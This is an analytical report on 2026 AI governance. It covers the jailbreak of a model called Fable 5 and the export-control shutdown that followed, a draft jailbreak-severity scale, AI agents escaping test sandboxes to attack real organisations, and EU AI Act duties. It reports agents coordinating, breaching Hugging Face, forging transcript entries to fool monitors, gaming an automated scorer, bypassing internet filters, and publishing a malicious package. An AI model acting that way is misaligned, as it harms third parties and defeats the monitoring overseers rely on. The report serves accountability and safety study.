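An executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", had also just asked developers to let the federal government examine such models 30 days before public release, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Compliance is voluntary. The order provides for a clearinghouse through which agencies share information on software vulnerabilities.

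Fable 5 came out a week after the order was signed, so no one could have followed the 30-day schedule starting from that date. Anthropic says that the government tested the safeguards "in the weeks leading up to the launch", which may or may not have been equivalent to following the schedule. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order, while Anthropic said it had explicit approval to deploy. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected. This confusion can arise when an order calls only for access, because a company can take an official's silence as consent.

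### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government about the finding. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he mentioned it during a scheduled call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a person familiar with Amazon's discussions says instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

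Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", Politico reported. On Friday, Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw the model. Amodei did not agree to do so. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information.

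At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report of the letter, says he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

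The order did not ban Fable 5 for Americans. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Even some of its own employees would have lost access. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick had determined that safeguards against "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong hands, were now adequate. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's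 report.

### Amazon as investor, distributor and tester

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and, according to Jacobs, could invest another $20 billion. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and supplies much of the company's computing. In April, it was one of the first organisations to receive Mythos, to test its own software. So Amazon, which reported the flaw, would profit from the model's success, and its customers were using the model.

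As an investor, Amazon had a financial reason to keep such a finding quiet, which makes its warning more credible than the same warning from a rival. But Amazon is also a cloud provider with customers to protect and government contracts to keep, and it might have been blamed if it had known of a serious flaw and said nothing. Amazon has not explained why it gave the warning. It told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model. Nobody has established whether Jassy expected the government to act against Claude Fable 5.

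The case partly fits what advocates of polycentric governance describe, since one organisation noticed a possible error in another's product and spoke up despite its investment. But the finding reached the government through a conversation between a chief executive and the treasury secretary, and an academic researcher with the same result would have had much more trouble arranging one. Axios reported that at least five other companies also contacted officials, but did not name them or describe what they had found.

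### Four readings of the same finding

Anthropic said on 12 June that the finding was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The next day David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, gave the fullest public version of the administration's case. He said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the barrier between a consumer product and the capabilities of a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused.

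Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research report because Anthropic sent it to her and asked for her opinion. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the directive misguided and said the model had only done what people who defend software need it to do. Other security professionals organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. The letter had 54 signatories at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*, and later more than 100.

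| Party | What it had examined | How it read the finding | Its position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The report, and its own tests of weaker models | A minor bypass that gave attackers nothing new | Its main product was at stake |
| The administration | Amazon's findings, checked with the NSA | A serious warning that Anthropic dismissed | Responsible for national security, and already in conflict with Anthropic |
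| Katie Moussouris | The report | Ordinary defensive work that a useful model must be able to do | Chosen by Anthropic, but says she is unpaid |
| Signatories of the open letter | In most cases, not the report | A capability needed for secure software and available elsewhere | Many use such models in their work |

Moussouris is the most useful witness outside the two sides, though Anthropic selected her. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order she was criticising, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (Willison, 2026). She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The signatories know a great deal about what AI models can do for attackers and defenders, but their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found because, by her account, they had not read the report.

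### The facts

The most important factual question was whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done. Anthropic tested this during the suspension. It reported on 30 June that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could also produce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities.

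The signatories made the same claim about GPT-5.5 and Kimi. They also argued that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which contradicts Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. Anthropic's defence depended only on the tasks in Amazon's report being easy, and its tests support this fairly well. But these are the company's own tests, and outsiders could not repeat them without the report. The NSA's assessment could confirm or contradict the results, but the public has only an official's statement that it amounted to proof.

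The two sides also disagree about what happened on the Friday. A senior White House official said the administration had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. A person close to the company denied this and said Anthropic was given a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. The accounts are partly compatible, because there was time for both an ultimatum and a long argument. An Anthropic source put the call that set the deadline at 1 p.m., so the deadline would have expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter arrived. Anthropic says that by then it had received only verbal evidence from the government, although it had seen a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

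Amazon's finding may not have been the only reason for the directive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, which came after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses of its models. Sacks denied that the directive was connected to that dispute. If officials had other reasons, Anthropic could have been right about every detail of Amazon's report and still failed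 to change their minds.

### How serious it was

People who agreed on all these facts could still have disagreed about the danger. Anthropic and Moussouris judged the finding by the model's output, which they thought was of little use to an attacker. Officials were more concerned that the safeguard had failed. They had heard Amodei compare the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, and two days after the release somebody had found a way past the protections. They worried that even if the first result was harmless, a second bypass might produce something worse.

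This worry is reasonable, but it applies to every frontier model. CNAS reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, a far broader failure than the one Anthropic describes. The June directive was the first use of these export powers against an AI model, so GPT-5.5 had faced no such order. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That answer is consistent only if the bypass gave access to the abilities that set Mythos apart, which Anthropic denies.

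The parties also weighed the harms of a shutdown differently, so they could have disagreed about how much risk would justify one even if they had estimated the risk identically. The signatories argued that removing the model hurt defenders, who use it to repair software before attackers find the flaws. Officials emphasised what an attacker might do with it.

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. She seems to have been wrong that it couldn't be fixed, but at least partly right about the harm to defence, because Anthropic admits that the classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. She later criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" for keeping her fellow defenders from using the best tools.

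A 99% success rate is also less secure than it sounds. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it might detect the repeated attempts through its monitoring. The figure also covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so it is little evidence about techniques nobody has found yet.

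The classifier left open the question of how dangerous the original finding was. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the classifier made little difference to attackers, who could already get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic may still have had good reason to add it, since the government wanted the bypass closed and customers wanted the model back.

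CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". This would be the best independent evidence in the case if CAISI had published it with its methods and results, but the quote comes from a brief summary by Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. Even a favourable result would leave some doubt about the finding itself, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one dangerous gap, but it would count against the view that Anthropic had released a carelessly protected model.

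### Who had the right to decide

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order did not come from a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The open letter asked for much the same, and also for time to repair a fault before the government acts. Officials thought they had offered Anthropic the chance to repair the fault and had acted as a last resort when the company declined.

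Lutnick relied on powers that Congress had granted to control exports. The Commerce Department can tell a company by letter that a particular product needs a licence, without first making a general rule. He cited provisions on technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, found some factual basis for the concern in the models' reported capabilities, but said that nobody had used these grounds before for a licence requirement covering every foreigner in the world. An essay for the Harvard Law Review blog raised the more basic question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

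A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Members of Congress also questioned it in an 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Commerce under secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to. Several senior officials had discussed the model by phone, and the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. But no established procedure required anyone to hear evidence from Anthropic or CAISI before Lutnick signed the Commerce Department's letter.

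Neither the classifier nor CAISI's tests could settle whether Lutnick had the legal power to restrict access. He restored access by withdrawing his order, without conceding that he had lacked that power. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that he then said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Jacobs and Politico describe the executive order as a request for access and do not mention approval. An official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration, and another person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime".

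Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These commitments would give officials more evidence before the next release, but they do not specify which results would justify stopping it.

### The jailbreak severity scale

Companies and officials had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was, which was part of the trouble in June. Anthropic began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

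The draft that Anthropic published has five levels of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). They run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
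- **Breadth** is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. The final level can't be lower than this, but it can be higher, for example if the developer has no quick remedy or if one of the outputs is dangerous enough by itself. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

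In an invented case, a tester finds a jailbreak in March that lets a model detect a type of flaw in home routers that no other public tool can. The capability gain is high, perhaps 3 out of 4. Breadth is modest, because the technique works on several brands of router but only one type of flaw. Ease of weaponisation is low, because an attacker would need many attempts and would have to write the attack program without the model's help. Discoverability is zero, because the tester needed months to find the technique and told only the developer.

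Suppose these scores put the finding at CJS-2. The developer cannot use an approaching product launch as a reason to lower it to CJS-1. It can raise the level to CJS-3 if one of the flaws affects millions of routers and the manufacturer has no repair ready. If someone posts the technique online in April, discoverability rises to its maximum and the total goes up. If two free models can detect the same flaws without a jailbreak by September, a new assessment would give a capability gain of zero and therefore CJS-0, even though the technique is still easy to find.

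Anthropic's own example works the same way. In it, a hypothetical jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software. The finding would have been severe in December 2021, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The rule makes sense for a single jailbreak, since an attacker gains nothing from a difficult route to something freely available. It could work badly across the industry, because each new model that can do something dangerous raises the baseline, and later jailbreaks that unlock the same ability score lower. If several developers release models with the same weakness, each can cite the others' models to argue that its own weakness adds little risk.

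The rule also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. Anthropic says weaker models could do everything that the jailbreak Amazon found made possible. If so, the capability gain was zero and the finding would be rated CJS-0. Amodei made essentially the same argument to officials on the phone. The rule is worth keeping because a scale without it would produce many false alarms, but someone other than the developer should run the comparison with weaker models.

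### The CNAS criteria

CNAS published Ben Hayum's alternative on 26 June, four days before Fable 5's return was announced. Hayum also proposes four criteria, which partly match Anthropic's.

| Anthropic's draft | CNAS | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Unlocks | Both consider what attackers could already get, but CNAS starts from how dangerous the content is |
| Breadth | Universality | CNAS also counts jailbreaks that work outside cybersecurity, for instance on biological weapons |
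| Discoverability | Diffusion | CNAS asks how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique |
| Ease of weaponisation | No direct equivalent | Anthropic counts the effort of turning a technique into an attack |
| No direct equivalent | Depth | CNAS asks whether the jailbreak survives a long conversation or a long task by an AI agent |

Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer is much less worrying than one that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours, and Anthropic's draft covers this difference only indirectly. But CNAS offers no scores or levels, so two assessors using its criteria could have trouble comparing their conclusions.

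The larger difference is over who does the assessing. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for receiving reports of jailbreaks, reproducing them, trying them on other companies' models and judging their severity. Under such a process, Jassy could have sent Amazon's report to them, and the government would have tested Anthropic's claim about weaker models itself. CNAS then wants a response in proportion to the risk, which could be a patch, broader changes to the safeguards, access only for users with verified identities, or a complete shutdown. The directive of 12 June, issued within about a day of the first call, came close to a complete shutdown.

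A government assessor might not be neutral, especially when its own department is considering the restrictions. Reproducing an attack and running it on a dozen models could also take days, and officials who fear an imminent attack may not want to wait. CNAS accepts that its process would inform the decision but not make it.

### Can a scale drafted by developers bind a government?

The scale is a private proposal, and the commerce secretary's powers come from export law, so Lutnick could send another letter even if Anthropic rated a finding CJS-0. The scale would constrain officials only if Congress or an agency wrote it into a rule, or if the government accepted it in an enforceable agreement. The rule against lowering a score restrains the developer, but it gives little protection if the same developer chose the scores.

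A voluntary scale could still have changed the conversation on 12 June. Officials and Amodei spent much of it arguing over whether the jailbreak was "serious", a word that each side could define as it liked. Agreed criteria might have narrowed the argument to whether weaker models could do the same things, which CAISI could have tested over a weekend. Officials might not have accepted the result, particularly if suspicions about China also influenced them.

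The companies drafting the scale sell AI models or access to them, and all would benefit from lenient scores, so a government would be unwise to adopt their draft unchanged. It could keep the criteria, have an independent body do the scoring, and add a table that links each level to a response. So far, Anthropic has committed to a specific response only for the most severe jailbreaks, for which it promises to begin work on safeguards as soon as it confirms the severity. As of 22 November 2026, almost five months after Fable 5's return, Anthropic still described the scale as "an early draft" and was asking for comments.

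## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

A person had to carry out the jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. A few weeks later, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems, although nobody had told them to attack those organisations. The models were working as agents, which can use tools such as a command line and carry out a task in many steps. Testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out how well the agents could hack, and relied mostly on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to keep the agents away from real targets.

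Logs recorded most of what the agents did as it happened, so the delays in these cases were largely the time it took somebody to read the right log, understand it and tell the people affected.

### The incidents and their dates

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, during a test called ExploitGym. The test asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and bring back a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working alone, exchanged messages on a server meant only to supply them with software. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They entered its production systems, took credentials and copied some private data and code.

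After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but their machines were connected. In the most serious case, a model reached a database belonging to a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target.

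A post by OpenAI (2026) describes two more incidents, one from a test by the contractor Irregular and one from a test by AISI. Meta disclosed another a day later.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after an alert on 19 July | 20 July | 21 July | 9 days from the start of the attack to notice |
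| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, with one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July | 88 to 117 days from the earliest incident to notice |
| OpenAI model tested by Irregular | Not given | 29 July, when Irregular told OpenAI | Given, but without a date | 4 August | 6 days from discovery to publication |
| OpenAI model tested by AISI | 25–28 July | 3 August, when AISI told OpenAI | Given, but without a date | 4 August | 6 days from AISI's discovery to OpenAI's |
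| Meta model tested by Irregular | Not given | Not given | Not given | 5 August | Cannot be calculated |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, after going to the police but before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI realized its agents were responsible on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and it told Hugging Face the same day. Nearly all of the nine-day delay came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

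The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the breaches, and without Anthropic's review they might never have learned of them. Anthropic gives only the month of its earliest incidents, so the table shows a range.

Meta has disclosed the least. It confirmed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a weakness in another company's systems, but it had not released a full incident report when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites one unnamed source who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems, which Meta had not confirmed. Without the date of the breach, outsiders cannot work out how long the victim went without a warning.

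### Three warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence well before the attack. Its technical report of 26 August lists three occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

On 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the software server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

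The third warning was more obvious. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that somebody had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI shut the server down, blocked the routes it knew about and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at the time, but responders had described it on 27 June. As in Gerlak's study, what the specialists knew had not reached the executives. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

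OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if true, this is only weak evidence that the system would catch a different attack, because OpenAI expanded it after studying this one. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the person on call had again decided to let the run continue. OpenAI therefore now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

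### One contractor, several developers

Irregular, a security company with offices in Israel and the United States, ran the tests behind all three of Anthropic's incidents, Meta's incident and one of OpenAI's. It had no reported role in the Hugging Face attack, which began on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or in AISI's test.

Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as the one on 30 July. It traces that issue to one test scenario about a malicious employee at a medium-sized company. Its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real web address, and internet access was on by mistake. Models attacked the real site in a handful of runs, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot.

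This account leaves out part of what Anthropic reported. Anthropic says its three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. In another, the model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. All three shared the mistake of an open internet connection, so checking the fictional company's name would have prevented only one of them.

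The warning spread quickly once somebody had recognised the problem. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and Irregular says it had fixed the fault before Anthropic's announcement the next day. The companies have not said when the OpenAI and Meta models were tested, so it is unclear whether this came in time to protect anyone. If both breaches had already happened by 27 July, the warning could only help the victims clean up.

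A warning in April would have had a much better chance of preventing later incidents. The transcripts already contained Anthropic's first incident, and both Anthropic and Irregular admit that they could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly or monitored them better. If either had found the incident then, Irregular could have closed the connection for all its customers. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, places Anthropic's breaches between April and July, so at least some came later and were probably preventable.

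OpenAI could also have helped other developers by sharing what it saw in May. Its agents got out through a software flaw and Anthropic's through an open connection, but the news that another company's agents had reached the internet was still enough for Anthropic to start a review within two days. It identified all three incidents the day after that. If OpenAI had sent such a warning on 26 May and Anthropic had reacted as fast, Anthropic would have found its April incidents before June. It might not have reacted as fast, because a note about an agent's unexpected web traffic is much easier to ignore than a break-in at a well-known company.

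AISI's experience suggests that a warning alone is not enough. It began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as real attackers do. AISI told the agents which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told The Record that it had found no harm and had notified the people and platforms affected.

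Irregular tested models for several developers, so it was in the best position to see that they had the same problem. But they were also its customers, and it timed its public report to follow their statements "out of respect for their respective processes". Such confidentiality is normal for a contractor, but it means a developer might learn of a fault in a shared test only when a competitor or the contractor chooses to mention it. Irregular now calls for clearer arrangements for organisations to share information.

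### What METR and Redwood Research could see

OpenAI invited outside investigators in late July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, the company supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. Allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that the agents in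 their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had parts missing, however, they believed they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity there. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, but could not question the research model that had done most of the attacking because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Agents running that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They describe their answers as preliminary.

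OpenAI chose the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions, but not how training had produced this behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company had responded. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check the developer's remedies, work that could take weeks or months.

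OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their substantive findings.

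### Where the two accounts differ

OpenAI and the investigators agree broadly on how the attack unfolded but not on its purpose. OpenAI says its agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) reported the same explanation in July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. The agents did not submit these flags because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

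As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the forged flags instead of breaking into another company to get around it.

The disagreement affects how to prevent such incidents. If the agents were looking for answers, OpenAI could reduce the incentive by keeping answers off the internet, but this would have made little difference if they already had them. Developers would do better to remove tasks that cannot be solved honestly, because those tasks led most agents to start looking for ways to cheat.

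The figures for impossible tasks are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI found that no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible by the intended method. One possible explanation is that models obtained some of the accepted answers by other methods, and the scorer did not check which method they used.

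The accounts also differ on tampering. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts contained such false entries, although all the cases they found were small and obvious tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors used different records from the ones it gave the investigators, but neither report makes clear whether they did. OpenAI now relies heavily on monitoring transcripts, so it needs to know whether an agent can falsify them. In both accounts, the agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and paid little attention to human reviewers.

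### Who stopped what

The companies themselves made most of the decisions to stop. OpenAI began disabling ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July. Four days later, it found another version from the same family still running and shut it down, so even a developer with full control of a model may not know everywhere it is in use.

Anthropic acted on weaker evidence, stopping all its cyber evaluations on 23 July after it had seen signs of internet access but before it had confirmed any breach. The OECD summary also reports a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a narrower pause, limited to the higher-risk environments it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

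OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks in August and restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In another incident on 20 September, an agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

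OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Of these decisions, this one came closest to what a safety case is supposed to achieve, because the company acted on test results before the model reached the public.

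Public bodies mostly sought information from the companies. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent Meta a letter about its sandboxes, its monitoring and its rules for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. On 30 September an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was probably not a response to the attack. Such inquiries can bring out documents that a company would not have published, and laws such as California's SB 53 require reports of some incidents, but neither an inquiry nor a report stops a training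 run by itself.

### Do voluntary pauses show that the system works?

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without a court order, and OpenAI gave up the launch of a new model. The companies also learned from each other, as advocates of polycentric governance hope. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, which led Irregular to examine its tests and warn OpenAI about a second incident. Anthropic told two organisations about breaches they had not noticed, and it published its findings six days after making them. A regulator that had to gather evidence and draft an order would probably not have moved faster.

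A list of announced pauses will make developers look more cautious than they are, because companies rarely announce that they considered a pause and decided against it. On 27 June OpenAI's staff had good evidence but let the run continue, and on 7 July the company restarted its tests after two days. The public knows about both decisions only because a serious breach followed and OpenAI chose to describe them.

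OpenAI also made those decisions about risks that fell largely on others. A longer pause in July would have delayed its test results, while much of the harm from restarting too soon fell on Hugging Face, which had no say and did not know it was at risk. OpenAI would therefore tend to set too high a threshold for pausing, even if it judged the probability of harm correctly. It seems to have misjudged that probability too, since the agents were back on the internet within a day.

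The outside investigation did not test these judgements, because its scope did not include OpenAI's response. Nobody independent has published an account of why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, or who approved the restart on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its processes, and it plans to clarify who has the right to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify those affected and approve a restart. This plan suggests that its staff were not always sure who had those rights. The assessors who began working inside the company in November may learn more, although their agreed questions mostly concern training and monitoring.

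So the pauses are good evidence that developers will stop once they recognise a serious problem, but much weaker evidence that they will recognise it in time or wait long enough before starting again. OpenAI's 30-minute rule addresses the first weakness. Under it, the staff on call on 27 June would have been expected to pause the run, because they had confirmed that the activity was real. But OpenAI can change the rule, and outsiders would probably learn that someone had ignored it only after another breach.

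## Evidence duties along the supply chain in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties that companies cannot waive, unlike OpenAI's 30-minute rule. Developers must record what they know about their models, give part of that information to firms that build on the models, and show more of it to regulators. The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended text.

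### Who owes evidence to whom

The Act calls both the developer of a general-purpose model and the maker of a system that contains one a "provider". Every developer must keep technical documentation of its model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found (Article 53(1)(a)). It has to share this documentation only if the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority asks for it. System makers get a separate, less detailed set of documents that should let them understand the model's capabilities and limits and meet their own duties (Article 53(1)(b)).

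The Act places further duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it treats as posing systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale across the EU. It presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Under Article 55(1), developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A developer that publishes its model under an open licence is exempt from much of the paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

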